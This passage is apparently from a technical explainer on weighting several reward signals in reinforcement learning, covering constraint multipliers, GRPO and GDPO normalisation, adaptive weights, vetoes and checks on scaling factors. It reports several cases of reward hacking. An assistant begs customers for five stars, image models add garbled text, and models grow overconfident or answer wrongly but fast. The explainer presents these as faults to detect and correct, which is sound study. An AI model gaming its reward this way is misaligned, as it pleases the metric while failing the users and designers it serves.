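Some people who can't state an exchange rate can still say what is acceptable. A manager may not know how many rating points a minute is worth, but may know that the company has enough phone lines for bookings that average five minutes. The designer can then ask the assistant to maximise satisfaction subject to that limit, and let the software find λ:

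new λ = λ + η·(mean minutes − limit), or 0 if the result is negative

The agent trains on satisfaction − λ·minutes as before. After each batch of bookings, the software raises λ if the average was over the limit and lowers it if the average was under. The step size η (eta) determines how far λ moves.

Take a limit of 5 minutes, a step size of 0.02 and a starting λ of 0, and suppose the assistant always learns the best behaviour for the current λ before the next batch:

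| Batch | λ | Behaviour | Mean minutes | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 12 | +0.14 |
| 2 | 0.14 | B | 6 | +0.02 |
| 3 to 11 | 0.16 to 0.32 | B | 6 | +0.02 each time |
| 12 | 0.34 | C | 3 | −0.04 |
| 13 | 0.30 | B | 6 | +0.02 |
| 14 | 0.32 | B | 6 | +0.02 |
| 15 | 0.34 | C | 3 | −0.04 |

From batch 13 on, the assistant repeats B, B, C. Over each cycle it averages exactly 5 minutes and a satisfaction of 3.67, the highest average satisfaction possible within the limit. λ stays close to 0.333, the value at which B and C tie.

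The designer can't simply deploy the version of the assistant left after the last batch. It could be B, which takes 6 minutes per booking and would use up the company's phone lines, or C, which gives customers worse bookings than necessary. The designer has to keep both versions and use B for two customers out of three and C for the rest. If the company wants to treat everyone the same, the best behaviour within the limit is D, but this method never finds it because the agent maximises a weighted sum in every batch.

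A step size that is too large causes further trouble. With η = 0.2, λ jumps from 0 to 1.4 after the first batch, and the assistant then cycles through C, C, C, B, C and A. The average is still 5 minutes, but satisfaction is only 3.42, and one customer in six waits 12 minutes. A real agent also needs time to adjust to each new λ, so λ should change more slowly than the agent learns. The right step size also depends on the log's units. If the log switches from minutes to seconds, η has to be 3,600 times smaller, because the excess is 60 times larger and λ has to be 60 times smaller.

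### The exchange rate behind a limit

The limit replaces λ as the number somebody has to choose, and every limit implies a λ:

| Limit on mean minutes | Best mix of behaviours | Satisfaction | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B for 1 in 3, C for the rest | 3.33 | 0.333 |
| 5 | B for 2 in 3, C for the rest | 3.67 | 0.333 |
| 7 | A for 1 in 6, B for the rest | 4.08 | 0.083 |
| 15 | A for everyone | 4.50 | 0 |

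λ is the amount of satisfaction the company would gain by relaxing the limit by one minute. At a limit of 5 minutes, an extra minute is worth a third of a rating point. The manager should look at this figure after training, because it may reveal that the limit is stricter than anyone intended. Small differences in the limit can matter a great deal here. A limit of 5.9 minutes implies a λ of 0.333, while a limit of 6.1 implies 0.083, and a manager who rounds to "about six minutes" could mean either.

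With a limit of 15 minutes, λ falls to 0 and the assistant ignores time. That's fine if the only concern is the number of phone lines. If customers also mind waiting, the designer should keep a fixed penalty per minute in the reward and let the software add to it when the average exceeds the limit. No behaviour can meet a limit of 2 minutes. The assistant settles on C, the average stays at 3 minutes and λ never stops rising, which is a sign that the target is impossible.

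Limits and fixed exchange rates also respond differently when conditions change. Suppose the airlines' websites slow down and every behaviour takes twice as long. With λ fixed at 0.2, the assistant switches from B to C, so the average time stays at 6 minutes and satisfaction drops to 3.0. An assistant with a 5-minute limit would keep raising λ, because even C now takes 6 minutes. A limit makes sense when the number comes from outside, such as from a contract or the capacity of the phone lines. If the limit is just a guess at a reasonable trade-off, a fixed λ is easier to defend, because it doesn't change whenever the websites get slower.

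The designer also has to say what the limit applies to. An average of 5 minutes allows some customers to wait for half an hour. To prevent this, the designer could limit the share of bookings that take more than 10 minutes. The update rule stays the same, with that share in place of the mean.

### Weights that follow unmet targets

When there are several targets, a designer can shift weight towards the one furthest from being met. Some trainers of language models also adjust their reward weights during training. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (Yuh and Jain, 2026) does this for software that teaches people to land a simulated drone. Before each attempt, the tutor decides whether to help with the controls and whether its feedback should be positive, neutral or negative. Its reward is a weighted sum of three parts, for matching learners' confidence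 to their skill, keeping their workload suitable and advancing them to the next stage.

After every ten attempts, the software calculates how badly each objective is doing, with confidence, workload and performance all on scales from 0 to 100:

- V₁ = (confidence − performance)²
- V₂ = (workload − (100 − performance))²
- V₃ = (shortfall of performance below 85)² + a penalty for inconsistent performance

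It then gives each objective a target priority proportional to exp(0.25·V), moves the weights towards these priorities and computes a new tutoring policy. A small extra term discourages abrupt changes.

This formula is very sensitive to small differences. Suppose a learner's confidence is 6 points away from where it should be and their workload is 4 points away. V₁ is then 36 and V₂ is 16, so the priority on confidence is exp(5), or about 150 times, the priority on workload. The software concentrates almost entirely on confidence, even though both problems are small and similar in size. The tutor's priorities depend only on the last ten attempts, whereas the rule for λ accumulates, raising λ a little after each batch over the limit until the average comes down.

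Yuh and Jain tested the tutor on 40 people. It gave one objective priority throughout for 24 of them and changed the priority for the other 16. The people whose tutor concentrated on workload ended with the highest average score, 934 out of 1,000, and those whose tutor concentrated on progress had the lowest, 652. The software gives progress priority when people are performing badly, so these scores don't show that concentrating on workload works better.

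The study also doesn't show that changing the weights helped. All 16 people had adaptive weights, and Yuh and Jain acknowledge that they can't tell whether people did better than they would have with fixed weights. They still take the lack of significant differences between most groups as a sign that learners benefited, but the results would look much the same if the weights had no effect. They would need a comparison group whose tutor keeps the equal weights that everyone started with.

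## Weighting several rewards when training language models

The methods so far assume that the agent trains on exactly the reward the designer wrote. Software for training language models usually rescales the scores before training on them. Adding the subrewards first and then rescaling the total preserves the designer's exchange rate between them, but rescaling each subreward before adding makes the exchange rate change from one prompt to the next.

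### Adding the rewards first

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for training language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, the software scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An answer's advantage is the z-score of its reward within its group. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. The group mean is the baseline, so the method doesn't need a trained value function.

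When there are several rewards, trainers commonly add them and apply the formula to the total. Suppose the booking assistant is a language model that handles the same request three times, once each in ways A, B and C. At λ = 0.2 the total rewards are 2.1, 2.8 and 2.4, so the advantages are −0.95, 1.04 and −0.09, and training moves the assistant towards B. GRPO subtracts one number from every total in the group and divides the results by another, so one rating point still offsets five minutes.

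The division does discard the size of the differences. *GDPO*, which NVIDIA researchers published in January 2026, illustrates this with groups of two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In one group, the answers have totals of 0 and 1, and in another they have totals of 0 and 2 because the better answer earned both rewards. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, so it reinforces an answer that earned one reward as strongly as an answer that earned both.

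### Normalising each reward first

The researchers' alternative, also called GDPO, calculates a z-score for each reward within the group and adds these up:

advantage = w₁·(z-score on reward 1) + w₂·(z-score on reward 2) + …

It then normalises the results again across all the prompts in the batch, so that advantages don't grow as the designer adds rewards. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

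| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1 and 1 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

The GDPO column leaves out the batch step, which rescales both rows alike.

One of the paper's other examples doesn't work. Three answers each have a total reward of 1. The first two earned only the first reward, and the third earned only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and the paper claims that GDPO would not. But with equal weights GDPO also gives zero, because each answer's z-score on one reward is the negative of its z-score on the other.

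The table shows that leaving out the division also separates the two groups. According to *GDPO*, DeepSeek leaves it out when training its V3.2 model, where it combines rewards for correct outcomes and consistent use of language with length penalties.

The researchers compared all three methods on tool calling, where a model has to call the right software functions with the right inputs. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters five times with each method and averaged the results:

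| Training | Average accuracy | Answers in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO beat GRPO by 1.7 percentage points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

This comparison doesn't show why GDPO did better, because GDPO both distinguishes more combinations of rewards and changes their relative weight. In the plain sum, getting the format right is worth only a sixth of the full range of the correctness reward, whereas GDPO scales the two rewards to have the same spread. The change in weight can't explain everything, though, because the version that never learned the format used the same sum as ordinary GRPO, which learned it fairly well.

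### Accuracy against a token limit

Language models that reason before answering often write far more than they need to. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Each model wrote 16 answers to each problem.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned brevity first, whether trained with GRPO or GDPO. Its length reward was nearly perfect within about 100 training steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO, and with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

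The researchers lowered the weight on the length reward to reduce its influence on the 7-billion-parameter model. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a difficult American maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised that share. The researchers attributed the small effect of the smaller cuts to the length reward being much easier to earn.

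Some of this insensitivity would occur even with perfect training. Suppose that on a hard problem a long answer is correct 50% of the time and a short one 20%. If brevity has weight w, the long answer's average reward is 0.5 and the short one's is 0.2 + w. The short answer therefore has the higher average reward at every weight above 0.3, so training with a weight of 1, 0.75 or 0.5 favours the same behaviour. Similarly, in the booking assistant example, every λ between 0.083 and 0.333 selects B.

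The researchers had more success with a conditioned reward, which rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. It is an interaction term, like the one that penalised waiting time only for completed bookings. On the hard problem, the short answer now receives 0.2·(1 + w), which is 0.4 at a weight of 1, so the long answer scores higher. On an easy problem where long answers are correct 95% of the time and short ones 90%, the short answer still scores much higher. The model therefore learns to write long answers only on problems where length helps.

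| 7-billion-parameter model on AIME | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The over-long answers were concentrated on harder problems, as the calculation predicts. With GDPO and the conditioned reward, 12.3% of answers exceeded the limit on AIME, compared with 1.4% on MATH, which is easier. The weight also became a more reliable control, as lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers on both sets.

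Whether the conditioned reward is better depends on what the designer wants. It raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on AIME and changed it by −0.4 to 1.9 points on the four other maths tests, but more answers exceeded the 4,000-token limit on all five. A designer who needs a strict limit would choose the separate reward.

Adding a third reward can worsen results on the first two. When the researchers trained a model to write code, they added a reward for programs that run without errors. With GDPO, the share of faulty programs on the TACO problem set fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the share of test cases that the programs passed also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%. On CodeContests, the share of faulty programs fell from 13.2% to 2.5% and the pass rate hardly changed.

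### An exchange rate for every prompt

Under GDPO, the scaling factor on each reward is its weight divided by its standard deviation in the group, and the model writes a new group for every prompt. When a reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is largest if half the answers earn it and small if nearly all or nearly none do. With equal weights and 16 answers, the value of brevity therefore varies like this:

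| Correct answers | Short answers | Value of brevity relative to correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 15 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 16 | Brevity has no effect |

If the one short answer in the second row is wrong, GDPO gives it an advantage of about 2.8 before the batch step, compared with 0.7 for a long, correct answer. Training therefore reinforces the wrong answer about four times as strongly. GRPO would give the two answers equal advantages. If the designer cuts the weight on brevity to 0.5, its relative value on this prompt falls to about 1, which is what a designer might have expected from equal weights. This may be another reason why GDPO responded so little to the weights, though it can't explain why GRPO didn't respond either.

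The booking assistant would have the same problem. On a route with one flight a day, satisfaction might have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across the group, while minutes have one of 3. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 points then offsets three extra minutes. On a route with many airlines, where satisfaction has a standard deviation of 0.9, it takes a gain of 0.9 points to offset the same three minutes. Although no customer asked for this, the assistant learns to spend extra time most readily where doing so improves satisfaction least.

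A designer who has already obtained λ from customers also has to be careful when switching algorithms. If they replace GRPO with GDPO but keep the weights of 1 and 0.2, the software applies the 0.2 to z-scores, and A wins instead of B, as it does with normalised network outputs.

Varying the rate can help the model learn a difficult skill. If only one answer in 16 is correct, that answer is the best evidence the model has about how to solve the problem, and GDPO gives it extra influence. But GDPO gives a rare success the same boost whether the model solved the problem or kept the answer short, even if one matters more than the other. The designer could get a stable rate by measuring the spreads once before training and then fixing them, as Tuccio and colleagues did.

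The rate becomes extreme when one reward stops varying. In the tool-calling experiments in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), correctness varied within 61% of groups during the first ten training steps, but later within only about 10%. In the remaining groups, the advantages depended only on differences in format.

This is risky when every answer in a group is wrong. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, trained models that can produce several tokens at once, and rewarded them for both correctness and speed. If all the answers to a problem were wrong, only speed distinguished them, and the model learned to produce wrong answers faster. This happens with both GRPO and GDPO, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences in speed. The researchers therefore discarded every problem with no correct answers. They also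 discarded problems where all the answers were about equally fast, since these taught the model little about speed. A conditioned speed reward would instead give every wrong answer the same reward of zero, so the model would not be rewarded for producing wrong answers faster.

### When one reward drowns out another

Despite these drawbacks, several groups adopted GDPO during 2026 because one reward can dominate a plain sum simply because of its scale. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models to solve maths problems without access to the correct answers. One reward, ranging from 0 to 1, was the fraction of the model's other answers to the same problem that agreed with the one being scored. The other measured how confident the model was in each token, on a scale that depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. When the researchers added the two before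 normalising, the confidence reward influenced training roughly ten times as much as the agreement reward, and accuracy was lower.

Normalising each reward fixed the imbalance, but training still broke down at around step 240. Both rewards are higher for answers to which the model already assigns a high probability, so the model can raise them by becoming more certain and less varied in its answers without becoming more accurate. Because the rewards share this flaw, no choice of weights would have removed it. The researchers prevented most of the damage by adding a penalty on the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the loss of variety. With the penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended training with about 89% of its best score on a set of school maths problems, while the scores of models trained on either reward alone fell to zero.

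Joarder and colleagues gave both rewards a weight of 0.5, and Zhai and colleagues also used equal weights. NVIDIA's researchers did the same except when they were studying the weights. Equal weights on z-scores are a sensible starting point when nobody knows how much of one reward is worth giving up for another, but choosing them doesn't mean judging the rewards equally important.

### Weights that follow the model's progress

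If a model masters one reward early, the designer may want to shift weight to the others. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, did this at Amazon while training a 14-billion-parameter model to judge other models' answers. Their model writes out a discussion between several imaginary judges before giving a verdict. It receives four rewards:

- The outcome reward is 1 for a correct verdict and gives partial credit if some of the judges were right earlier on.
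- The discussion reward favours judges who change their minds for good reasons.
- The efficiency reward favours discussing a case only when that helps, and is lowest when a discussion turns a correct majority into a wrong verdict.
- The format reward checks the structure of the text, and reaches its maximum after about 50 steps.

The designer sets a target score for each reward. At regular intervals, the software calculates

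proposed weight = weight · (1 + α·(target − average reward))

and moves the weight a small part of the way towards this value. The constant α is larger when the reward is below its target than when it is above, so weights rise faster than they fall. Suppose α is 1 below the target and 0.5 above it, and the weight moves a tenth of the way each time. If the outcome reward averages 0.4 and its target is 0.9, its weight rises from 1 to 1.05. If the format reward averages 1 with the same target, its weight falls from 1 to 0.995.

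The researchers tested fixed and adaptive weights with both algorithms, and measured how often the resulting judges agreed with the correct labels on two benchmarks:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Adapting the weights helped about as much as switching from GRPO to GDPO, and combining the two worked best.

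Qian and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that a fixed weight on a mastered reward can't shift to harder ones. This can't be the whole explanation under GDPO, because once every answer in a group has the correct format, the format reward adds nothing to the advantages, whatever its weight. The weight matters more when almost all of the answers have the correct format. If 15 of 16 do, the other one gets a z-score of −3.75 on format, which can outweigh a correct verdict. A lower weight on format limits that effect.

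The target scores and the upper limits on the weights together determine the exchange rates between the rewards, as λ did for the booking assistant, so the designer has to be able to defend both. If the designer sets a target that the model can't reach, the weight on that reward keeps rising until it hits its limit, much as λ kept rising when no assistant could meet a two-minute average.

Other researchers adapt the weights to the variation within each group or to conflicts between rewards, but the benefit isn't consistent. When Zhai and colleagues added one such method, SAW, to GDPO for training models to write database queries, average accuracy rose from 71.6% to 72.2% with a 7-billion-parameter model but fell from 67.3% to 65.9% with a smaller one. The smaller model's results varied so much between runs that the fall may be due to chance.

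### Gates and vetoes

Sometimes a reward should apply only to certain prompts, or should only be able to cancel another reward. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used both ideas to train image generators. Their three main rewards were predicted human preference, the presence of everything the user asked for, and the absence of things the user didn't want. They normalised each reward over the whole batch instead of each prompt's group, so within a batch the exchange rates between rewards are the same wherever all three apply. They set all the weights to 1 without tuning them.

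On open-ended prompts, the third reward can penalise reasonable artistic choices, such as adding flowers when someone asks for a country road in an Impressionist style. The researchers therefore added a gate that turns the reward on only when the user seems to want the prompt followed strictly. When an AI judge compared the trained model's images with the original model's, the gate raised the trained model's win rate from 60% to 64%. When the researchers used a different model of human preference, the gate raised the win rate from 52% to 58%.

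They used vetoes against tricks the model had learned for raising its preference score, such as adding garbled text or making a requested cartoon look like a photograph. If a detector finds such a trick, the software cancels any above-average preference reward for that image, but it gives no reward for avoiding the trick. When the researchers instead added the detector's verdict to the sum as a fourth reward, the win rate was 53%, compared with 63% for the veto. With the other preference model, the figures were 42% and 57%.

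The veto avoided the harm that the extra reward did, but it didn't raise the overall win rate. A model trained without any detector won slightly more often, at 64% and 58%. The two models had different strengths, and the one trained with the veto was more often preferred for its clean text. Averaging their parameters gave the best results, 66% and 63%. These differences are uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once and chose the best of five checkpoints using the same prompts they reported results on.

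For the booking assistant, a veto would suit a habit such as begging customers for five stars. The designer would cancel the benefit of a high rating whenever the assistant begged for it, so the assistant would gain nothing by begging, and the relative weight of satisfaction and minutes would stay the same in all other conversations. Rewarding every conversation without begging would instead give the assistant an extra source of reward unrelated to the trip.

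### A sum that means "good on every property"

An earlier proposal gets a similar effect without detectors. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) considered models that should be both helpful and harmless, with a separate reward for each property learned from human comparisons. If trainers simply add the two rewards, a very high score on one can make up for a poor score on the other.

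Their method compares each answer with a reference answer that is just good enough, and transforms each reward before adding:

transformed reward = ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(reward − reference reward))))

Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. The transformed reward is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good enough on that property. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so if the judgements on the two properties are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good enough on both.

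| Answer | Probability of being helpful enough | Probability of being harmless enough | Sum of original rewards above the references | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The original rewards treat the two answers as equally good. The transformed rewards favour the balanced one by a factor of about 1.8.

The transformation works because it makes the exchange rate depend on how good the answer already is. A small increase in an original reward raises the transformed reward in proportion to the probability that the answer is not yet good enough by that measure. For the lopsided answer, this probability is 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness, so a small improvement in helpfulness counts 55 times as much as an equal improvement in harmlessness. GDPO's exchange rates also vary, but they depend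 on the scores of the other answers in the group.

The same property limits how much one reward can compensate for another. Once an answer is as helpful as the reference, further helpfulness can add at most 0.69 to the sum. This limit also reduces the benefit of exploiting errors in the learned reward, which are most likely at very high scores.

The designer still has to use judgement when choosing the references. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the untrained model's scores on the same prompt. A stricter reference on one property gives that property more influence. The assumption of independence can also fail, for example if people who find an answer offensive mark it as unhelpful too.

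The researchers varied how far training could move the model from its starting point. At every setting, the transformed sum led to larger improvements than the plain sum when a separate model evaluated helpfulness and harmlessness together.

### Giving each reward to the tokens that earned it

GRPO and GDPO both give every token in an answer the same advantage. If a database query has the correct format but selects the wrong column, the credit for the format can outweigh the penalty for the error, and training then makes the whole query more likely, including the wrong column. Changing the reward weights doesn't solve this, because a larger penalty for the error also applies to the correct parts of the answer.

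Zhai and colleagues estimate which tokens each reward depends on. For each reward, they show the model the prompt along with the information the checker uses, such as the correct query or an error message. They then remove that information and measure how much the model's prediction of each token in its own answer changes. If removing the correct query changes the prediction mainly at a wrong column name, that name gets most of the penalty. In the main experiments, they distribute half of each advantage according to this measure and spread the other half evenly. The token multipliers average 1 over the answer, so each reward keeps its overall influence.

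For database queries, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy to 73.2%, from 71.6% with GDPO. When the researchers shuffled the multipliers among the tokens, accuracy fell to 71.0%, so the gain came from matching the multipliers to the right tokens. The method helped most when there were many rewards. With 5 to 13 instructions per prompt, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction in a new set rose by 2.4 percentage points for one model and 3.2 for another.

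In tool calling, which used only two rewards, final accuracy was close to GDPO's, but the model learned the format much sooner. After ten steps, it used the correct format 97% of the time, compared with 2% under GDPO. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer.

The method can't assign credit for length, because no particular token makes an answer too long. For example, a booking assistant could learn which words led to the wrong travel date, but its time penalty would still apply evenly to the whole conversation.

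## Checking the scaling factors before and after deployment

Scaling factors can be wrong whichever method produced them. A customer may misread a question, an engineer may change a unit, or the agent may find an unforeseen way to raise a metric. The designer can check for some of these faults with arithmetic before training, but others show up only in the behaviour of a trained agent.

### Stating the factors as plain trade-offs

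An absurd exchange rate is much easier to notice in a sentence than in a formula. At λ = 0.2, one rating point offsets five minutes. The rating scale is four points wide, so no improvement in the rating can justify more than 20 extra minutes, even for a honeymoon. If a rating point is worth $10 to the company, a minute is worth $2 and an hour of a customer's time is worth $120. If a manager can't accept one of these statements, either λ or the $10 figure is wrong.

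Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten rewards in detail, nine of which allowed a simple comparison between a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Hardly anyone would choose the crash, but it scores higher under seven of the nine rewards. The table shows two of those seven, followed by the two rewards under which the parked car scores higher.

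| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing a junction with blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so wrecking the car offsets a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The roundabout reward subtracts 10 for a collision, which a car driving at 5 metres per second regains in about a fifth of a second. A crash also ends the drive, so the car loses any reward it would have gained by continuing. But under both rewards, a drive that ends in a crash scores higher than not driving.

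The other two rewards fail a stricter test, which asks how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. For the junction, if p is the share of drives that succeed, the two are equal when

0.8p − 10.1·(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 0.835, or about five successful drives for every crash. The route is about 20 metres long, so the car could crash every 0.11 km. The figure for LeTS-Drive is 1.02 km. (The paper gives the LeTS-Drive crash as −516, which omits the speed term from the penalty, but the 1.02 km matches −2,342.) Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even with one crash every 1.02 km, the car would crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

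These calculations depend on assumptions, such as a 1 km route where a publication gave no length, and one of the seven rewards was for a racing game. Knox and colleagues also discuss why a designer might choose a lenient penalty, since a harsh one may teach an agent early in training never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

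Newer driving rewards need the same check. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal, subtracts 0.75 for each collision and lets the agent keep driving afterwards. An agent that collides once on the way to its goal therefore scores 0.25, more than the 0 it would get by never moving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the rewards in use, a small bonus for every time step without a collision. On its own, that bonus would reward a car for staying parked.

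### Finding where the behaviour changes

An exchange rate can sound reasonable and still be too uncertain to use, so the designer should vary each factor across its plausible range and check whether a different behaviour gets the highest reward. For the booking assistant, B gets the highest reward when λ is between 0.083 and 0.333, so λ can fall from 0.2 by a factor of 2.4 or rise by a factor of 1.7 without changing the result. If customers' answers put λ between 0.125 and 0.25, the estimate is precise enough to choose B. A range of 0.05 to 0.4 would leave open whether B is the best choice.

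When the true λ is only slightly past a threshold, choosing the wrong option loses little. Choosing B instead of C loses 0.05 rating points if the true λ is 0.35 and 0.5 points if it is 0.5.

The thresholds depend on the measured metrics too. If C's true rating is 3.4 instead of 3.0, B and C tie at λ = 0.2. The thresholds also vary between requests, so a λ that is safe for ordinary trips can be right at the threshold for unusual ones. The trip with several stops, for example, had its threshold at exactly 0.2.

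Rescoring old conversations with a new λ is quick, but it covers only what the assistant already does. After retraining, the assistant might find a behaviour that isn't in those conversations. The designer should therefore rescore first and then retrain at a few values of λ near the thresholds.

Testing different scaling factors takes less computation when the agent receives them as inputs, as Ultes and colleagues' dialogue agents did. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) trains simulated drivers this way to get a varied population. Each driver earns 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and loses C·(1 + 0.1·speed) for hitting another vehicle, where C is a random number between 0 and 1 that the driver receives as an input. At 10 metres per second and C = 0.5, the penalty for a collision equals the reward for four waypoints. A designer could vary C and watch the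 driving change. But when C is 0.5 or higher, a collision also ends the trajectory, so a sudden change in behaviour around 0.5 might come from that instead of the penalty.

### Logging each subreward and its influence

A total can hide a subreward that does nothing or one that decides everything. Logging the subrewards separately helps, but their sizes alone can mislead. Suppose the designer adds a politeness score, and the assistant earns 5 points for it whatever else it does:

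| Subreward | A | B | C | Best behaviour without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | C |
| −0.2·minutes | −2.4 | −1.2 | −0.6 | A |
| Politeness | 5 | 5 | 5 | B |
| Total | 7.1 | 7.8 | 7.4 | |

Politeness contributes the most points but has no influence, since B wins with or without it.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early way to measure influence during training. Its agent, SAC-D, learns a separate value function for each subreward and chooses actions using their weighted sum. A subreward's influence is how much the agent's next adjustment to its action would change if that subreward were removed. Because the weighted values are summed, this change equals the subreward's weight times the slope of its value function at the chosen action. A subreward whose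 value function is high but flat, like politeness in the table, therefore has little influence.

In one test, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk over obstacles. It received a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had far more influence than the reward, and in many episodes the robot stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues cut the weight on the falling penalty to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, much as Knox and colleagues recommend for collisions. With this change, the robot made more progress early on and learned faster, although it eventually learned to walk even without the change.

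Three patterns in the logs call for a closer look:

- **A flat subreward** may mean that the agent has mastered it, that the logger is broken or that nothing the agent does affects it. In a simulated moon landing, several of the subrewards never had much influence, which MacGlashan and colleagues took as a sign that they might be unnecessary or need more attention.
- **A dominant subreward** often points to a mistake in the units, such as a log that has switched from minutes to seconds.
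- **A falling subreward** may be the price of a gain elsewhere. If a new version of the assistant earns 4.6 points in 8 minutes, the total rises from B's 2.8 to 3.0 while customers wait a third longer. The company has to confirm that it wants this trade.

SAC-D's measure describes the current policy, so it can't predict what the agent would do after retraining with other weights. It also needs value functions, which GRPO doesn't learn. The number of subrewards to check is growing because language models now write reward code. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) sorts the parts of 200 generated rewards for a racing game into categories. Two of these categories, avoiding collisions and overtaking without a collision, could both penalise the same crash.

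A designer without value functions can compare how each subreward scores similar outputs. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this when its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins too often. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared how its reward signals scored answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

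This comparison located the fault in one signal, which would have been hard to do from the total reward alone. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the words themselves earned the reward. OpenAI doesn't report how large the score differences were or how heavily it weighted the signal.

### Reading whole trajectories

Some faults don't appear in any subreward because nobody wrote a metric for them. To find them, somebody has to read what the agent did. The designer could read the conversations with the highest rewards, some chosen at random, and some that score well on satisfaction but badly on time, or the reverse.

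Knox and colleagues describe a way to test any suspicious behaviour. The designer estimates the reward for the trajectory as it happened and for the same trajectory with only the bad behaviour removed. Suppose the assistant begs for five stars at the end of a 6.5-minute conversation and gets 4.5 points, for a reward of 3.2. Without the begging, the conversation would have taken 6 minutes and earned 4.0 points, for a reward of 2.8. Begging raises the reward by 0.4, so it will probably become more common with further training.

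Reading thousands of trajectories takes people too long. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) give part of this work to a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. Their system splits an instruction into subtasks, trains robots on several candidate rewards and gives the model videos of the results. The model scores each subtask and describes what went wrong, and the system then rewrites the reward code.

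In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a goal while staying in contact with it. The robot soon delivered the package every time, but it did so by leaning its torso on the package, and it scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. The model detected that the robot wasn't using both hands properly, and the system changed the reward so that moving the package forward counted only while both hands touched it, which is another interaction term. The score for following the instruction rose to 0.68 over later rounds.

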